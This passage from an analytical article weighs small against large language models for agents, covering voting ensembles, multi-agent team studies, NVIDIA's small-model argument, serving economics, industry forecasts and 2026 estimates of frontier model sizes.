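$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

provided that *p* is above one half. The effect of *k* is enormous. With 99.9% accuracy per call, the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is as follows.

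| Lead needed to win the vote | Chance of an error-free solution |
| --- | --- |
| 1 vote | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap OpenAI model without hidden reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. The model took more than three million calls to solve the puzzle, and the solution had no errors.

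The system gave two wrong answers in a row for the same step more often than independent errors would explain, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these repeated errors by discarding answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of the very long answers were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 of the shorter ones, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular.

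MAKER and the earlier single models had very different budgets, so a better comparison is between models within MAKER. Cheap models made about as few errors per move as much more expensive reasoning models. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that gpt-4.1-mini saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

The models did not have to devise a strategy, because the prompt contained one. Every call also included the complete state of the puzzle, and the steps were identical in form. A short computer program can solve the puzzle too. Meyerson and colleagues intended this because they wanted to test whether models can carry out clear instructions, separately from whether they can work out what to do. Few agent tasks come with a correct plan and a million well-defined steps.

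### Teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on more realistic work. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results without a vote. In the others, the agents followed an orchestrator, debated each other, or did both. The researchers used six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The revised 2026 version covered 260 combinations. For the main comparison, each team used copies of the same model as the single agent.

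On average the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the video game Minecraft, using agents that worked separately cut the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams wasted effort on looking up recipes and checking an inventory that every agent could already see. On real software bugs, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than one agent.

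Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, but this cut-off is best treated as a rough guide. Agents that debated with each other did better than a single agent on a set of office tasks where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical evidence for the cut-off also weakened when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

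It is also unclear whether the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues state that every arrangement had the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But they also report that teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as single agents, and describe this as a difference in token use. If the teams did use more tokens, the average result of −0.3% overstates how well they would do on an equal budget.

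Mixing strong and weak models from the same company, or models from different companies, didn't help much either. In a small trial on web research, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points above the strong-only teams, mostly because of their strongest member.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more carefully by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens. The questions required linking several facts, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Again, each team used copies of the same model as the single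 agent.

With a budget of 500 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a pair of debaters 38.0% and a team working in sequence 37.6%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent came first or was too close to first for the difference to be meaningful. The teams did better at 100 tokens, but that is too few for any real reasoning. Tran and Kiela didn't count prompt tokens, which teams must send repeatedly, so the teams' total token use was higher still.

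Their explanation comes from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* a message that one agent writes from *C* for another. Then

$$I(Y;C)\ \ge\ I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that a model makes perfect use of everything in front of it, and real models often overlook facts in long or cluttered texts. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when the text is long or full of distractions, because a good summary may then be easier to use than the original.

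*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, teams of around eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, but total token use rose with every agent added.

These experiments mostly hold the model constant and test whether dividing the work helps. They show that it helps little unless the task splits naturally into parts, but they don't show that a team of small models loses to one large model.

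### Averaging networks when text is scarce

Another kind of ensemble, which has little to do with agents, addresses a shortage of training text. Laboratories may soon have more computing power than they can use on good new text, and would then have to train their models on the same text many times. A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and predicts new text less well. Training several networks on the text and averaging their predictions reduces this problem.

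Suppose one network gives the correct next token a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. Their losses are 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92. Averaging their predictions gives 50%, which has a loss of 0.69. The loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the separate losses, and averaging helps most when the networks disagree.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that on 200 million tokens of text, adding more networks of a fixed size led to a lower final loss than making one network ever larger. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), which used 100 million tokens, ensembles of four had a loss about 0.15 lower than single models with the same total number of parameters, so they typically gave the correct token a probability about 16% higher.

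Baron and colleagues at Q Labs, a research company, turned this into a scaling law in 2026. In their own summary of the work, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, add two terms to DeepMind's loss formula. One raises the loss when a large model sees the same text too many times. The other lowers it as the number of networks, *m*, increases, by an amount proportional to

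$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{\mu}$$

where μ is a constant from their experiments. This is zero for one network and levels off as more are added. The networks don't all need separate training runs, because a laboratory can save several versions of one network during a single run and average those.

The law is not evidence for small models, because the members of the ensemble would be very large. For 5 trillion tokens of text and 10<sup>29</sup> operations of training compute, the optimal ensemble under the law has about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule recommends, or roughly 1.7 quadrillion in total. That figure is a huge extrapolation from small experiments. Every member would have to run for every token, so in practice the ensemble would behave like one enormous and expensive model.

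### When an ensemble wins

The cost of checking can decide the matter by itself. Suppose a small model costs *s* per try and succeeds with probability *p*, a large one costs *b* and succeeds with probability *q*, and each check costs *v*. With a reliable checker and independent tries, the small model is cheaper per correct answer when

$$\frac{s+v}{p}<\frac{b+v}{q}$$

Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a large one costs 10 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. If checking is free, a correct answer costs on average 5 cents from the small model and 12.5 cents from the large one. If each check costs 5 cents, a correct answer costs 30 cents from the small model and about 19 cents from the large one. Running software tests costs almost nothing, but having a lawyer read five draft contracts to find a good one costs far more than any model.

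The work also has to be divisible into steps that a model can do without knowing everything else. In many agent tasks, only some of the work can be divided this way. In the Ansible repair, several cheap models could have written alternative patches, which could then have been compared by running the tests. The search that came before would have been much harder to divide, because what the agent needed to read next depended on what it had just found.

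Finally, the members have to make different mistakes, which a developer can measure before building the ensemble. If two runs each fail on 10% of a sample and their errors are independent, both will fail on about 1%. If both fail on the same 8%, the second run adds very little, and a third probably won't help much.

Large models benefit from retries and checkers too, so these conditions favour ensembles in general. Small models gain an advantage only if their price is lower by a larger factor than their success rate. That is most likely on easy calls, but if a small model gets a call right nearly every time, the developer doesn't need an ensemble.

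## 2025: the argument that small models will run most agents

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (June 2025), Peter Belcak and seven colleagues at NVIDIA argued that small models, each specialised in a routine task, can handle most of an agent's calls and leave only the harder ones to large models.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* defines a small model as one that a consumer device can run, which in 2025 meant up to about 10 billion parameters. The definition leaves out the number so that the limit can rise as devices improve. If laptops can one day run a 50-billion-parameter model at a practical speed, that model will count as small, so the forecast gets easier to fulfil over time.

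"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" claims that small models are already powerful enough for the language work in agents, better suited to it than large models, and "necessarily more economical" for the vast majority of it.

### The work that agents give to models

The evidence for the first claim is published test results. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and code while running about 15 times as fast. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. A small model that matches a larger one on a few tests can still be much worse at other things, but the argument only requires it to be good at what a particular agent needs.

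An agent's instructions and the program around it often confine the model to a small part of what it could do. A model in an expenses system, for example, might only read receipts and return the shop, the date and the amount. A small model trained on thousands of receipts could plausibly do this as well as a large general-purpose model.

The program that reads the answer also needs a strict format, with the right fields in the right order, and may fail if the model uses another. Belcak and colleagues therefore prefer a small model trained on a single format. NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI*, a blog version of the argument, goes further and claims that such a model won't drift into other formats because it isn't aware of any. That is an exaggeration, since a fine-tuned model has usually seen many formats in its earlier training. Another solution is guided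 decoding, in which software blocks any next token that would break the format. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) recommends it for small models, but it also works on large ones, so strict formats are a fairly weak reason to choose a small model.

Cheap fine-tuning is a better reason to use small models in agents. A developer can retrain one in a few hours on a graphics chip (GPU) and fix a fault overnight. The agent also produces training data as it works, because the recorded request and answer from each call are an example of the exact task the small model has to learn.

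### Ten to thirty times cheaper

Belcak and colleagues state that a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation to serve as one with 7 billion. Most of this difference follows from size, since the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters.

The gap in market prices was smaller. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives 2024 prices of 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and 90 cents for Llama 3 70B from the same provider. The larger model had almost nine times as many parameters but cost only 4.5 times as much. The smaller model was also faster, at about 400 tokens per second compared with 150, so the price ratio somewhat understates its advantage.

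NVIDIA's blog version gives the same range of 10 to 30 when comparing a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters with one of 405 billion, about 130 times as large. Because the range is the same for such different pairs of models, it is best read as a rule of thumb. In a talk Arize published as *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, Belcak added the condition that the operator has to keep the GPU saturated with work.

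Mixtures of experts complicate the comparison because their running costs depend more on active parameters than on total size. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses 3 billion parameters per token. At full load it cost 21 cents per million output tokens, slightly less than the 24 cents for a dense 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that a smaller model isn't always cheaper to run.

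### Converting an agent

Belcak and colleagues outline how a company could move an existing agent from a large model to small ones:

1. **Log the calls.** The company records every prompt, answer and tool call, except in conversations with the user. It encrypts the logs and limits who can read them.
2. **Clean the data.** Software removes personal and medical details and can paraphrase confidential documents to hide names and figures. About 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough to fine-tune a small model.
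3. **Cluster the tasks.** A program groups similar requests, which might reveal that the agent mostly extracts data or summarises one type of document.
4. **Choose models.** The developer picks one or more small models for each group, based on their test results, licences and memory needs.
5. **Fine-tune.** Each model trains on the examples from its own group, often with LoRA and sometimes by distillation from the large model.
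6. **Repeat.** The company retrains the small models and their router as new data comes in.

Agents that run often can more easily collect the data needed. If an agent makes a certain kind of call five times per task, it has to complete 2,000 tasks to supply 10,000 examples, and 20,000 tasks to supply 100,000. A customer-service agent at a large company might complete that many in a week, but an agent that prepares one annual report never will.

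The logs also contain the large model's mistakes. Belcak and colleagues suggest keeping only examples from successful tasks, which would remove some of these mistakes, but a task can succeed despite a bad call. The six steps don't include comparing the small model with the large one before the switch. Belcak partly filled this gap in the Arize talk, where he advised developers to build the first version on a strong general model and then keep adjusting the small ones until they reach the required quality and speed. The small models depend on an earlier large model, as Vicuna did in 2023.

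### Estimates for three agents

An appendix to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates how many of the model calls in three open-source agents could move to specialised small models. The last column of the table is a separate calculation of how much would still be spent on large models if every call used the same number of tokens and a large-model call cost 20 times as much as a small-model call.

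| Agent | Work for small models | Work left to large models | Calls that could move | Large models' share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaGPT, which imitates a software company | routine code, documents from templates | system design, planning, debugging | 60% | 93% |
| Open Operator, which automates workflows | simple commands, template messages | reasoning in several steps, long conversations | 40% | 97% |
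| Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen | repetitive clicks, learned sequences | changing screens, unexpected errors | 70% | 90% |

The percentages are judgements. For each agent, Belcak and colleagues listed the kinds of request it makes, decided which a small model could handle, and estimated their share of all calls. They provide no logs of how often each kind occurs and no trial in which a small model replaced the large one. Routine code might account for most of MetaGPT's calls or only a few, and a list of its functions doesn't show which.

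If the estimates are right, small models would handle most calls in two of the three agents, but at least nine-tenths of the money spent on models in all three would still go to large ones. Even so, the agents' owners would save 38% to 67% of their bills. The 40% estimate for Open Operator fits badly with the claim that small models are the better choice for the vast majority of uses.

### Whether larger models do even narrow tasks better

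Belcak and colleagues say the most popular objection is based on scaling laws, which predict that a large model will understand language better than a small one of the same generation. Critics conclude that the large model will also do better on any single task.

One of their replies is that scaling studies keep the architecture constant, while small models can benefit from designs of their own. This helps their case, but developers can also improve the designs of large models. Fine-tuning is a stronger reply, because a small model trained for a task then competes with a general model that wasn't. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a model with only 350 million parameters, fine-tuned on a collection of tool-calling tasks called ToolBench, outperformed large models on it. The training and test tasks came from the same collection, though, so the result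 doesn't show how the model would cope with unfamiliar tools.

They also reply that a small model costs less to run, so it can reason for longer or try several times, which works best when a program can check the answer. Finally, they argue that agents break hard problems into steps so simple that a deeper understanding of language helps little. However, a person or a model still has to choose those steps, and even on simple steps, small differences in accuracy accumulate over a long task.

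Suppose an agent makes 50 calls per task, any mistake ruins the task, and a large model gets 99.9% of calls right. The agent completes 95.1% of its tasks. If a small model that is right 99% of the time takes over 30 of the calls, the agent completes only 72.5%. If the large model costs 20 times as much per call, the switch cuts the cost of each attempt by 57% and the cost of each completed task by 44%. Sharma and Mehta propose cost per successful task as a standard measure, and using the small model greatly improves it, but the agent fails more than five times as often. That is acceptable if a failed task can be run again, and probably unacceptable if the agent pays invoices.

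Alexei Novikov raised a related problem in a letter that NVIDIA published in July 2025. He had noticed more people presenting large reasoning models as an alternative to agent workflows. If one model works through a whole task in a single long train of thought, fewer simple calls are left for small models. Belcak replied that small models can reason too, which is true but doesn't show that they could do the whole task.

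### The cost of an idle server

Another objection is that a few popular large models are cheaper to serve than many specialised small ones, because a central provider can keep its servers busy. A server costs the same per hour whether or not anyone is using it, so

$$\text{cost per token}=\frac{\text{cost per token at full load}}{u}$$

where *u* is the share of its capacity in use. Suppose that at full load a small model costs $0.50 per million tokens and a large one costs $10, or 20 times as much. If the small model's server is 3% busy and the large model's is 60% busy, the costs are

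$$\frac{\$0.50}{0.03}=\$16.67\qquad\qquad\frac{\$10}{0.60}=\$16.67$$

The small model has lost its whole advantage. If it were busy 10% of the time, it would cost $5, less than a third of the large model's cost.

A server could plausibly be only 3% busy. When Patil ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on one H100 chip, the cost per million output tokens was $0.31 at full load and $7.60 at one request per second, about 24 times as much. One request per second is 86,400 a day, enough for over 1,700 agent tasks of 50 calls each, and it used about 4% of the chip's capacity. Patil's requests were short, with 512 tokens of input and 256 of output, so an agent that resends a long conversation would keep the chip busier. At full load, users waited more than two seconds for the first token. When that wait was limited to 0.3 seconds for nearly all requests, the lowest cost was $0.37.

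Alibaba's cloud service had the same problem on a much larger scale. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Aegaeon* that 94.1% of its 779 models received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. The unpopular models therefore used roughly 16 times as many GPUs per request as the popular ones.

Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection is valid and that "the jury is still out", but they expect better scheduling and cheaper infrastructure to weaken it. Xiang and colleagues provide good evidence for the first part. The obvious remedy is to let several models share a GPU, but earlier systems changed models only when a request had finished. If each model receives λ requests per second and each request takes *T* seconds, the share of models that are busy at any moment is

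$$1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

At Alibaba, a typical unpopular model received a request every 27 seconds and took 17 seconds to answer it, so nearly half of such models were busy at once. A GPU could therefore serve fewer than three of them. The Aegaeon system can pause one model mid-answer, load another and resume the first later, which lets a GPU serve up to seven. In a trial with dozens of models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, it cut the number of GPUs needed from 1,192 to 213.

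This solution depends on a provider with many customers, so centralisation can help small models as well as large ones. A company that runs its own server is in a weaker position. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) puts the rent for one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, at about $2,241 a month. To match a provider that charges $0.60 per million tokens, the chip would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month, but it processed only about 288 million. It averaged about 110 tokens per second, while Patil's newer chip processed more than 6,000 at full load, so the test probably makes self-hosting look worse than it has to be. The comparison leaves out the cost of staff to maintain the server, and reasons other than price for running one, such as keeping bank records inside the bank.

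### The industry's head start

The last objection is that agents built on small models might have worked just as well, but the industry has already committed to large ones. Belcak and colleagues cite $57 billion of investment in cloud infrastructure in 2024, ten times the $5.6 billion market for the model services behind agents. They call this objection a "distinct possibility" but think the advantages of small models could still change the industry's course. They also attribute the slow adoption of small models to general-purpose benchmarks, which don't measure what agents need, and to the greater publicity that large models receive. NVIDIA's blog version attributes it to perception and company culture.

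The investment in data centres is a weaker barrier than it looks because the same data centres can run small models. A simpler explanation for the slow adoption is the cost of engineers. If switching to small models saves 57% of a $1,000 monthly bill, the company gains $570 a month, which won't pay for someone to log, clean and cluster the data and retrain the models. On a bill of $1 million a month, the same percentage saves $570,000, which pays for a whole team. If this explanation is right, small models should spread first among companies with very large bills. Belcak said in the Arize talk that one motivation for the paper was large business customers trying to improve their profit margins.

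### What would count against the NVIDIA forecast

Belcak and colleagues decline to give a timeline for adopting small models, and they keep large models for open conversation and difficult reasoning. Their forecast is therefore compatible with small models handling 40% of calls while a large model plans the work and accounts for almost all the spending. It is also compatible with slow adoption, which they can attribute to inertia.

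The argument that small models will run most agents would be weaker if fine-tuned small models failed too often on routine calls, or if they cost more than large ones once idle hardware and staff are included. In 2026, researchers began to measure how often they fail on routine calls.

The claim that small models are "necessarily" more economical is wrong as worded. The idle-server example refutes it, and the claim conflicts with the paper's own statement that the economics depend heavily on the case. The weaker claim that small models are usually cheaper for routine calls on a busy server is much more plausible.

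### Gartner's deadlines

In April 2025 Gartner, a market research company, predicted that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose large ones (Gartner, 2025). It didn't say whether this "usage volume" meant calls, tokens or something else. It also described fine-tuning a large model, or giving it company documents to consult, as ways to create a specialised model, so a large frontier model connected to a company's files might count as specialised.

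In July Gartner predicted that by 2027 more than half of the generative AI models that companies use would be specific to an industry or business function, up from 1% in 2024. The forecast counts models rather than calls, so a company with nine specialised models and one general model would be at 90% even if the general model handled nearly all the work. By October Gartner was giving 2028 as the date for the same threshold. None of the three forecasts is due yet.

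Gartner (2026) expects companies to spend $4.9 billion on specialised models in 2026 and $23.4 billion on general ones, which gives specialised models 17% of the total, up from 12% in 2025. These figures neither confirm nor refute the forecast of a three-to-one lead for small models, because the forecast is about use, not spending. If companies used small models three times as much as general ones and paid a fourteenth of the price, small models would account for about 18% of spending.

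The market for specialised models grew faster than Gartner had expected. In July 2025 Gartner forecast a market of $1.1 billion for that year, and a year later it put the 2025 figure at $1.6 billion. It also lowered its 2025 figure for general models from $13.1 billion to $11.4 billion. Changes in how Gartner classifies models may explain part of the difference.

### Bets from the industry

In *2026 is the year of fine-tuned small models*, the developer Laurie Voss predicted that companies would return to training small models, but told readers to take the prediction with "a heaping spoonful of salt". Voss argued that new frontier models no longer seemed much better than the last ones, so switching to them gave a company little advantage over its competitors. A small model trained on the company's own data could provide an advantage and cost less to run. Voss pointed to Airbnb and the code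 editor Cursor, which already used small, specialised models for different parts of its service.

Voss predicted "a lot more" fine-tuning in 2026, which is too vague to score. Gartner's estimate that spending on specialised models would triple that year suggests the direction was right, but spending on general models was also expected to double. The first of Voss's reasons has held up badly, because frontier models improved a great deal in 2026.

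In *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper*, Edwards (2025) reported similar views from about a dozen people Fortune interviewed at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, gave the clearest argument, saying that a model is sufficient once it can follow instructions in a limited field, use tools and communicate with other agents. Mozilla's chief executive described features of the Firefox browser, such as translation and page summaries, that run entirely on the user's device. IBM's venture fund had invested in Not Diamond, a start-up that sells a router.

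None of them gave a date or a number, so their forecast is too vague to score. Some of their examples have little to do with small models. Hodjat said his company uses large language models, though not the largest, and Arm, a chip designer, was building custom extensions on top of large models. Hodjat's threshold also depends on customers continuing to ask for the same tasks when better models make harder ones possible.

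### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a different kind of small model in a post that Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates to 27 June 2025. His "cognitive core" would have a few billion parameters and run all the time on every personal computer. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his description of a model that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". Unlike NVIDIA's specialists, which are small because each does a narrow job, the cognitive core would be a general-purpose model that looks up facts instead of storing them.

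Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October that laboratories train models on internet data in which a random page is mostly rubbish. Storing it all takes an enormous number of parameters, he said, and most of them do "memory work instead of cognitive work". He proposed using intelligent models to clean the data until mainly the useful patterns of thought remain, then training a much smaller model on the result, probably by distillation from a larger one. He thought that in 20 years people could have a very productive conversation with a billion-parameter model that looks things up when it needs to.

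Patel found this too cautious. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was already better than the original GPT-4, with about a hundredth of the parameters, so he wondered why the core shouldn't shrink to millions of parameters. Karpathy answered that a model needs some basic knowledge, because it can't think properly if it has to look everything up.

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke doubted that reasoning can be cleanly separated from knowledge. People learn to reason from concrete examples, and a model stripped of those examples might lose the skill too. Broad concepts may also need many parameters. Goedecke cited Anthropic research in which questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, but also "animal" and "pet" patterns in a larger one. Even a good small model may get little use if a better large one is available. People once said that GPT-3.5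 on a phone would be transformative, but by mid-2025 small models had passed GPT-3.5 and were still, in Goedecke's view, mostly toys or parts of larger systems.

Karpathy's forecast is not due until 2045. It does not cover the largest models, about which he told Patel he had no "super strong prediction". He thought they had shrunk because laboratories got more for their money from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training than from a bigger first stage.

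## 2025 to 2026: the largest models grow again

In autumn 2024, the press began announcing the end of scaling, according to Transformer. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed almost everyone and seemed to confirm that making models larger was no longer worthwhile. GPT-5 followed in August and strengthened the doubts. Each earlier GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less than GPT-4.5.

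### Why GPT-5 used less compute

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then post-train it by having it practise tasks and giving it feedback on the results. Until about September 2024, most laboratories spent around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Reasoning models then showed that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, so tripling pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add $4 million. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques could match the $202 million model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

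OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company didn't have time. Post-training takes many experiments, which cost more on a larger model, and Anthropic was winning customers with better coding models. Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months, while customers and researchers needed the same chips.

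These reasons were temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training stage would cost $200 million after eight months and would no longer be the cheap way to improve a model. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that good text or practice tasks might run short, and that training compute is hard to define when a large model writes the training text for a small one.

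A year later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the highest in a database of 1,102 notable models, according to Our World in Data. Vladimir Nesov, who writes forecasts of AI hardware and training runs, estimates around 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's forecast was right, although the estimate that confirms it is also Epoch AI's.

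The number of chips gives some independent support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. If each chip can do 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second and the run achieves 40% of that, 100,000 chips would do 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 54 days, a plausible length for a training run.

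You's forecast also included no new pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP until 2027. GPT-6 Astra came within 6% of that figure, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 passed it. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate, so this prediction can't be scored with any confidence.

### More compute doesn't fix the size

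Under the Chinchilla rule, GPT-6 Astra's training compute would suit a dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters. With ten times as much text per parameter as the rule recommends, the same compute would suit a model with fewer than 900 billion. In a mixture-of-experts model, these figures would count only the active parameters, and the total could be many times higher.

Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped", which normally means each token passes through some of the same layers more than once. Training then takes more than the usual six operations per parameter per token, so the same compute implies a smaller model. Post-training also used some of the total compute. OpenAI lists pre-training among the "big bets" behind GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't reveal the model's size either.

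Price is another weak clue. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra used a third as many tokens on coding tasks, and at the highest settings the two models cost about the same to run. OpenAI could therefore raise the price per token without making that work more expensive for customers, regardless of what it cost OpenAI to serve the model.

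### Published, reported and guessed sizes

The table separates sizes that developers have published or stated from reports and outside guesses.

| Model | Total parameters | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | published |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | published |
| Grok-3 and Grok-4 (2025) | 3 trillion | stated by xAI's chief executive |
| Grok-5 (announced in 2025) | 6 trillion | stated by xAI's chief executive |
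| ByteDance training run | up to 10 trillion | reported |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 1.5 to 15 trillion | guessed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 3.5 or 10 trillion | guessed |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | unknown | undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | unknown | undisclosed |

Many people credit Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, with bringing back very large models. The evidence for its size is indirect. Its successor, Mythos 5, costs $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6, and Nesov's guess of about 10 trillion parameters is based on estimates of Anthropic's computing power. The guess of 3.5 trillion is for Fable 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so at most one of these guesses can be right.

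In November 2025, Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 had about 3 trillion parameters. Thompson (2026), who maintains a large table of AI models, had estimated the same figure months earlier, and such estimates can rarely be checked. Thompson combines prices, test scores and the supply of chips, but also uses private information from laboratories, so outsiders can't tell how much of the estimate's accuracy came from the method.

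### Estimating size from factual recall

A more systematic way to estimate a model's size is to test how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. A developer can improve a model's reasoning without adding parameters, but a fact like the year a small university opened has to be stored because it can't be worked out from other facts. If any year since 1500 is plausible, storing the right one takes about nine bits. Models seem to store two to four bits of facts per parameter, so each such fact takes a few parameters.

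Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this into a test of 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. An easy one asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*. The hardest ones ask about tiny institutions, or for the field and one paper of a computer scientist whom few people have cited. Li gave the test to open-weight models with known sizes and drew a line through the results. In the revised version of the paper, which uses 93 models, a score *A* between 0 and 1 implies roughly

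$$N = 10^{(A-0.242)/0.159}\ \text{billion parameters}$$

A tenfold increase in parameters raises the score by about 16 percentage points, so a five-point error in the score doubles or halves the estimated size. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. The sizes of the largest closed models are harder to estimate, because only two of the 93 models used to fit the line have more than one trillion parameters.

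The first version, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly online. Chan and Sturgeon (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two serious problems. The first was in the scoring. Models lost a point for a wrong answer but nothing for "I don't know", and small models guess wrongly so often that many of their scores should have been negative. The code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, although the paper said it didn't.

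The adjustment made small models look better than they were, which flattened the line relating score to size. A tenfold increase in size added about 15 points with the adjustment and 28 without it. If a closed model scores 10 points above an open one, its estimated size is 4.8 times the open model's with the adjustment, but only 2.3 times without it.

Chan and Sturgeon also flagged 131 of the questions, mostly hard ones, as ambiguous or wrong. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica each have one too. After correcting both problems, they got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They took the drop as evidence that the method was unreliable and didn't present the new figure as the model's true size.

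Li largely agreed. He replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days, without any review, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He listed other reasonable ways to score the test, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Several of the scoring rules fit the open models about equally well, so the quality of the fit can't show which estimate is right.

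The revised version doesn't penalize wrong answers and estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The wide range reflects the uncertainty much better, but some of the estimates still make little sense. Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at 1.6 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 refusing to answer more often. Turning on hidden reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by 14.6 points, increasing its estimated size about eightfold.

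The revision also removed some apparent support for other guesses. Thompson has more confidence in figures when separate methods agree, and he had listed Li's original 5.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 as a match for his own estimate of about 5 trillion. Li's new figure is less than a third of the original.

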